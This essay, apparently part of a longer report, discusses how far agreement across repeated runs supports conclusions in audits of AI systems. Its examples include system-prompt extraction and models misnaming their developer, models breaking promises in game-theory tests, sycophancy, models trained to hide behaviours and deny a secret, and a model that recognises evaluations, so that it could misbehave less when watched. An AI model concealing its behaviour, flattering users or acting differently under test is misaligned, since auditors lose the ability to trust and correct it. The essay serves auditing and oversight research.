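A recovered text often names the company that made the model, which can be checked. In *Just Ask*, 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five of them named OpenAI, the most common wrong answer. A company is unlikely to tell its own model that a competitor made it, so this part of the text was almost certainly learned in training or invented.

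The researchers questioned the 11 models again with different methods. Six never named the right developer, two gave partly wrong answers, and three corrected their answers when the researchers pointed out which model was being used. For the six, agreement across runs and methods would have strengthened confidence in a false statement. Outsiders can recognize these self-consistent errors because they know who developed the models, but similar errors could easily exist in parts of the recovered texts that nobody can check.

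The score can also miss a direct contradiction. StepFun's Step3 named its developer as DeepSeek under three methods, OpenAI under one and, correctly, StepFun under another. It still scored 0.770 and counted as a success. As with any embedding measure, changing one name makes little difference to the score when the rest of the text is similar.

The score was still somewhat informative about this error. The paper identifies nine of the confused models clearly enough to match them with their scores, which average 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the other 32. As a test for this error, the score has an AUROC of about 0.75. The threshold of 0.7 loses this information because both groups pass. Some confused models also scored very well. Arcee's Trinity Mini, whose answers attributed it to OpenAI or DeepSeek, scored 0.876, slightly above Claude Opus 4.5.

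Earlier and later studies found the same problem. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. They attributed the errors to hallucination rather than to one company reusing another's model, because the models' outputs differed enough. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models with questions designed to provoke such mistakes. The share of conversations in which a model misidentified itself ranged from 0% to 82% across models. It fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

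A model giving its correct name isn't evidence of a system prompt. Developers can teach a model its name in training, and every run will then repeat it whether or not the prompt mentions it. Hugging Face notes that Qwen3 can identify its creator without a system prompt.

### A better test

A null control is easiest with an open model. The prober runs the model on a private computer with no system prompt and applies the same recovery method. The share of these empty runs that pass the agreement test estimates $c$. Runs with planted prompts containing invented details provide the estimate of $a$.

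In an invented example, 38 of 40 runs with planted prompts pass a test of general similarity, but so do 32 of 40 runs with no prompt. Passing then multiplies the odds of a real prompt by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the test instead requires the runs to agree on a detail that nobody could guess, and 28 runs with planted prompts and 1 run with no prompt pass, the factor is 0.70/0.025, or 28. Passing the second test is much stronger evidence of a real prompt, though this test misses 12 of the 40 planted prompts and the first misses only 2.

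For a closed model, an outsider can't remove whatever the provider adds. A control that needs no new queries is to compare texts recovered from different models. The 41 texts in *Just Ask* would give 820 pairs to compare. If texts from two unrelated models typically had a similarity of 0.8, then a similarity of 0.8 between two texts from one model wouldn't suggest a shared original.

Controls of this kind can change a conclusion. Patsakis and colleagues measured whether prompts from different companies arrange headings, lists and other elements in the same order, and found an average overlap of 0.038. When they shuffled the elements at random, the overlap was still 0.031, so they concluded that the prompts used similar elements but did not share an order.

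Distinctive details can provide strong evidence even from very few runs. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, and it answered correctly. It did so again when he supplied his own system prompt, which didn't mention the date. A model can't learn today's date in training, so OpenAI must have been adding it to the input. Another user had recovered a longer text, which began with the date and set a value called "oververbosity" to 3. Willison asked the model about this setting without supplying the number, and it answered "about 3/10". This supports that line of the text too, though a fairly concise model might have guessed a low number.

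Comparing exact wording also distinguishes texts better than comparing meaning. The prompts for Devin and GitHub's Copilot CLI had an embedding similarity of 0.893, but an overlap of only 0.001 when Patsakis and colleagues compared five-word sequences. A threshold based on shared wording would distinguish these two prompts. It would also reject some accurate paraphrases, so a text that fails it may still be accurate.

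Even when copies of a recovered prompt match, we still need to check where they came from. Patsakis and colleagues treat nearly identical files in two collections of leaked prompts as a sign of accuracy. That is reasonable if different people recovered the text separately, but one collector may have copied from another. Only 66 of the 407 files had such a near-duplicate.

The best check on a recovered prompt is the official version, where one exists. Patsakis and colleagues compared leaked Claude prompts with five that Anthropic had published for the same models. Four of the leaked texts contained between 76% and 94% of the official five-word sequences. The leaked Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompt contained only 38%, which could mean a poor recovery or a different version, since Anthropic doesn't publish every version.

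A close match between a leaked prompt and an official one confirms only the text they share. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. The extra text isn't suspicious in itself, because much of it concerns tools and the published Claude 4 prompts omitted tool descriptions. But an official prompt can't confirm the roughly 17,000 extra words, and anyone could add invented text to a published prompt. For those words, a prober still needs distinctive details, separate recoveries with the same wording, and a null control.

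## What agreement can and cannot show in audits of AI systems

When an auditor asks a model for the date of its newest training document, ten matching replies are only indirect evidence of the true date. Other audits measure how a system behaves, such as how often it breaks a promise, and each run is then a direct observation of that behavior. If a model breaks its promise in seven runs out of ten, the estimated rate is 70%, and the disagreement between runs is part of the finding.

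### When the behaviour itself is the target

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six standard games from game theory. In one, several people fish in a lake whose fish stock collapses if the total catch is too large. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked for its actual choice. They ran each scenario five times per model at temperature 1, took the most common choice as the model's decision, and counted a broken promise if that decision differed from the model's announcement.

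| Model | All five runs chose the same action | No action chosen by a majority | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 0.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.8% | 1.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 4.9% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 45.4% | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 21.6% | 29.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 broke about the same share of promises, but Claude's repeated runs were unanimous about twice as often. Someone who knows the scenario can usually predict Claude's choice, whereas DeepSeek's often changes from run to run. The share of broken promises alone does not show this difference.

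Taking the most common choice also discards information that a behavioural audit needs. If a model broke its promise in three of five runs in every scenario, the vote would record 100% broken promises, although the model kept its word 40% of the time. A deployed agent usually acts once, so the rate per run is the one that matters. The two rates can differ by at most the average share of runs that went against the vote. That share was 2% for Claude, 13% for GPT-5 and 31% for Qwen3-30B. Claude's 56.6% is therefore close to its rate per run, but Qwen's 29.4% could be far from it. (This is approximate, because the published rates weight the six games equally and the agreement figures don't.)

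Agreement also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Suppose a model promises to catch two fish in each of five runs, then catches three, four, five, three and four. The number of fish varies between runs, but the model breaks its promise in all five.

Five matching runs are weak evidence about any single scenario. With 95% confidence, they show only that the model chooses that action at least 55% of the time. Pooling the scenarios provides more evidence. If Claude departed from its usual choice in 1.5% of runs in every scenario, all five runs would match in about 92.7% of scenarios, which is the observed rate. But only one or two of the 756 scenarios would have just three matching runs, and about 16 did. Claude's departures are therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, which an auditor would want to examine further.

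Even a unanimous result applies only to the situation tested. The prompt told the models to maximise their payout, and the researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and more runs of the same prompt wouldn't test it either.

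### Models as repeated readers of documents

Some auditors use models to read large numbers of documents, and repeat the reading to check the results. Here too the question is one of fact, but a person can usually look up the answer in the document.

Piccioli and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 twice on Italian tax judgments and found that the two runs agreed with each other less than two human experts did. They also compared the model with each expert. On legal issues, the F1 scores were 72.7% and 83.6% against the experts and 78.3% between the two runs. On citations, they were 74.8% and 73.8% against the experts and 73.2% between runs. The two runs differed from each other about as much as the model differed from the experts, so a good part of the model's apparent error may be random variation between runs.

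However, agreement between runs can't reveal what both runs leave out. The two experts listed an average of 2.35 and 1.85 issues per judgment on the 20 judgments they both read, while the model listed 1.50. In a second run over all 50 judgments, the model listed only slightly more issues than in the first (1.66 compared with 1.56). Every run used a prompt that asked for the main issues and stated that there were typically one or two, which probably pushed all the runs towards the same omissions.

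Checking citations against the document worked much better. Of the 264 citations in the model's first run, 31 were false. A program that searched the judgment for each citation removed 29 of these, along with only 7 valid ones. Most of the false citations concerned general legal principles, and 12 of them were phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't principles. A second run could easily repeat this mistake, since it seems to come from how the model identifies legal principles.

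Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, used three models to extract results from reports of cancer trials. The models together proposed a value for each cell of a table, then reread the source and corrected the value over three rounds. The system labelled each value high, medium or low confidence according to how consistent it was across the rounds. Each round started from the value left by the previous round, so the rounds weren't independent runs.

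| Confidence label | Values | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 (90%) |
| Medium | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Low | 34 | 8 (24%) |

The confidence labels are useful for deciding what to check first, since about two-thirds of the medium- and low-confidence values were wrong. But 71 of the 114 errors (62%) were in the high-confidence group. A high label multiplied the odds that a value was right by only about 1.6, and most of that group's 90% accuracy reflects the system's 86% accuracy on the whole table.

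Ren and colleagues traced 50 of the 71 high-confidence errors to problems in the sources. Some figures were too low in resolution to read precisely, and some trials had several publications with different results. Because rereading a low-resolution figure doesn't make it clearer, the researchers also sent high-confidence values from such sources to human reviewers. They estimate that this would raise accuracy among high-confidence values to about 97%.

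The same study used models to decide which of more than 2,200 registered lung cancer trials met a set of criteria, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times. A single DeepSeek model's accuracy barely changed between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points), yet it found only 58.3% of the eligible trials. When five copies with different assigned roles, such as a strict regulator and a permissive clinician, assessed each trial and people settled the unresolved cases, the share found rose to 92.6%.

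The five copies of Gemini 3 Flash left only about 44 trials for people to settle. The published scores imply that about 22% of the trials finally accepted were still ineligible. Assigning roles made DeepSeek's copies disagree on the trials that needed review, but Gemini's copies mostly accepted the same ineligible trials. Because the copies agreed, those trials were not sent to the reviewers.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audits published claims that a compressed model, one made smaller to need less computing power, performs as well as the original. Two separate sessions of a language model extracted the details of each claim, and the second couldn't see the first one's output. Singh warns that both sessions share a prior, so they can misread a source in the same way and appear to confirm each other. Singh therefore doesn't report a coefficient of agreement between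 raters, which would imply that the sessions were independent.

The two sessions agreed on each of two yes-or-no style questions for all 11 sources that both had extracted. With only 11 sources, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. This comparison also leaves out a larger disagreement about which sources to extract. Two sources appeared only in the first session and 12 only in the second, though the second session's list included some that it had logged as exclusions.

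A person then reconciled the two extractions, but the final table still contained a quotation that appears nowhere in its source. A model had written the sentence based on a number in a table. A later review of the full text of every source found the error. Singh says the first check to add is an independent human reading of some of the sources.

### Combining many investigations

Auditors also use AI agents to look for problems nobody has specified in advance. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic tested such an agent on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single investigation identified the goal 13% of the time. When an outer agent ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings into one conclusion, the success rate rose to 42%. The investigating agents could inspect some of the model's internal features, so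 an outsider who could see only the model's text would probably do worse.

This gain comes from having more chances to find the right answer, not from agreement between investigations. If each investigation succeeds 13% of the time, a majority vote would usually discard the right answer, but ten independent investigations would include at least one success 75% of the time ($1-0.87^{10}$). The outer agent then had to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones, so it weighed the reports against each other instead of simply counting them.

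A finding that only one investigation reports may be the most valuable one, and the auditor can test it rather than discard it because the other investigations missed it. Suppose nine investigations find nothing and the tenth reports that the model flatters users who mention their profession. The auditor can write 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user mentions a profession, and compare the replies. The disputed claim about a hidden goal then becomes a question about behaviour, which repeated runs can measure directly.

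In the document studies, Singh reports rereading the source table for every number on which the two sessions differed. In each case both numbers were correct, but the sessions had recorded different parts of the same results, such as five tasks in one and a single task in the other. A vote would have treated these differences as contradictions.

### Repetition as a measure of noise

Comparing those prompts is also difficult because two replies can differ by chance even when the prompts are identical. Aniko Hannak and colleagues faced the same problem with search engines when they studied how much Google personalised its results in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). Two people may see different results because of personalisation, but also because their searches reached different data centres or the index changed between searches.

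To separate personalisation from noise, the researchers ran paired controls. Two identical accounts make the same search at the same moment, and any difference between their results is noise. A third account differs from them in one feature, such as its search history. If its results differ from a control's more than the two controls' results differ from each other, that feature caused the excess. This comparison doesn't require knowing which search results are correct. With 200 volunteers, the researchers found that personalisation changed 11.7% of results on average.

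The same design works for language models, and for short answers the excess has a simple form. Suppose a model gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one condition and $q_k$ under another. Two runs differ with probability $1-\sum p_k^2$ within the first condition, $1-\sum q_k^2$ within the second, and $1-\sum p_kq_k$ across the two. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

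$$\text{excess disagreement} = \tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

The excess of disagreement across conditions over the average disagreement within them is zero only if the model gives each answer at the same rate under both conditions. For example, suppose a model answers A in 70% of runs and B in 30% under one condition, and A in 90% and B in 10% under the other. Pairs of runs differ 42% and 18% of the time within the two conditions, an average of 30%, and 34% of the time across them, so the excess is 4 percentage points. A majority vote would miss this change because A is the most common answer under both conditions.

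A closely related calculation can test whether an API serves the model it advertises. A company that hosts an open model might save money by running a compressed version of it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared samples from commercial APIs with samples from the weights that Meta had published for four Llama models. Their measure extends the formula above by giving partial credit to texts that are similar but not identical. They found that 11 of 31 API endpoints had a different distribution of outputs than the published weights did. In trials with known alterations, the test detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten samples per prompt.

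Comparing benchmark scores would be a much weaker test. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same questions. In 145 of them the two had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right, so the score didn't change. An auditor who looked only at the score would have concluded that the two models were the same.

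*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text outputs struggle to detect small changes such as mild compression, or a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. These tests also require samples from the genuine model. Nobody outside the company has those for a closed model, so an auditor can only compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. This comparison can show that something changed, but not which version was the advertised one. A difference could also come from a new sampling setting or an added system prompt, even if the model is the same.

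### Stable answers that change with the setting

Researchers often ask models survey questions about values, such as whether the state should reduce income differences. A model might agree in all ten runs, then disagree in all ten when the options appear in reverse order. Each answer is perfectly repeatable, but the change suggests that the model has no settled answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' answers to questions about cultural values were highly unstable across presentation formats.

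An auditor who wants to describe a model's values has to vary the wording of a question as well as repeat it. If nearly all the variation in answers is between wordings, the effective number of runs is close to the number of wordings, however often the auditor repeats each one.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how far chatbots' moral judgments can shift even when the wording stays the same. The researchers sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the API and the chat website that ordinary users see. They ran each prompt five times by each route, in new conversations, and submitted the API and website prompts within seconds of each other so that model updates wouldn't affect the comparison.

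One of the nine tests measures sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It uses pairs of posts about personal conflicts, in which the second post reverses who is in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times has contradicted itself. As with logical consistency checks, the pair can expose the problem without anyone deciding who was right. Agreement between repeated runs could miss it, because a sycophantic model could side with the writer in every run of both posts.

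Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 percentage points better on this test through the API than through the website. Yet averaged over the nine tests, two runs had the same outcome 96.7% of the time through the API and 95.7% through the website. An auditor who used only one route would have seen consistent results and had no reason to suspect that the other route's would be so different.

Agreement between runs sometimes falls along with accuracy. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT 5.4 Thinking was 19.0 points less accurate through the website than through the API, and agreement between its runs was 18.4 points lower. Across all systems and tests, agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the website, and accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API. These agreement figures can overstate how often runs gave the same answer, because Wang and colleagues counted two runs as agreeing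 if both were right or both were wrong, even when the wrong answers differed.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. For the five models with such prompts, agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the website's 94.8%. But the average gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Two systems can be equally consistent and still give different answers, so similar agreement is poor evidence that an auditor has reproduced the deployed product. The companies don't disclose which version of a model the website uses, so part of the gap may come from different models and not from the website itself.

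Agreement measured in an audit therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and published evaluations often omit details that readers need to identify it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they had in full text gave the evaluation date, and 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on.

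### Systems that conceal or recognise a test

In the cases so far, the runs have accurately reflected what the system does in the setting tested. In two further cases, the runs could agree with each other and still be misleading.

If a model denies knowing something in every run, that agreement is no evidence of whether it is telling the truth. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes models trained to keep a known secret, including one that writes replies suited to a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. An auditor could ask it ten times and get ten denials, but a model that really didn't know would also give ten denials. The same problem arises with the models in AuditBench, which researchers trained not to admit to their hidden behaviours.

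Such a model may still reveal its secret through its behaviour. The auditor could ask for gift suggestions or clothing advice in many new conversations and compare the replies with those of a control model. If the replies consistently suit a woman although the prompt gives no clue, they are evidence against the model's equally consistent denials. This is one reason to observe a model's behaviour repeatedly rather than repeatedly ask about it. The method works only if the secret affects behaviour that the auditor thinks to test.

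The other case is a model that recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, but this doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result.

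If suspicion did change its behaviour, however, repeated tests could agree only because the model suspected it was being tested. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of audit runs, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them, and an audit of 100 runs has a 67% chance of finding nothing. If the audit finds nothing, the usual calculation would put the model's rate of misbehaviour below 3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, its true rate there is 9.5%. More audit runs would narrow the estimate around 0.4%.

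An auditor who can read the model's reasoning could compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't. If 96% mention one, a thousand runs would include about 40 that don't. A clear difference between the groups would be a warning, but finding none wouldn't be reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that raise no suspicion may differ in other ways. Outside auditors often can't see the reasoning, but they can make the test look more like ordinary use, for example by running realistic tasks through the public website, and check whether the results change. If the behaviour stays the same as the tests become more realistic, it is less likely to be explained by the model recognising the test. Matching runs in a single setup can't show this, however many there are.
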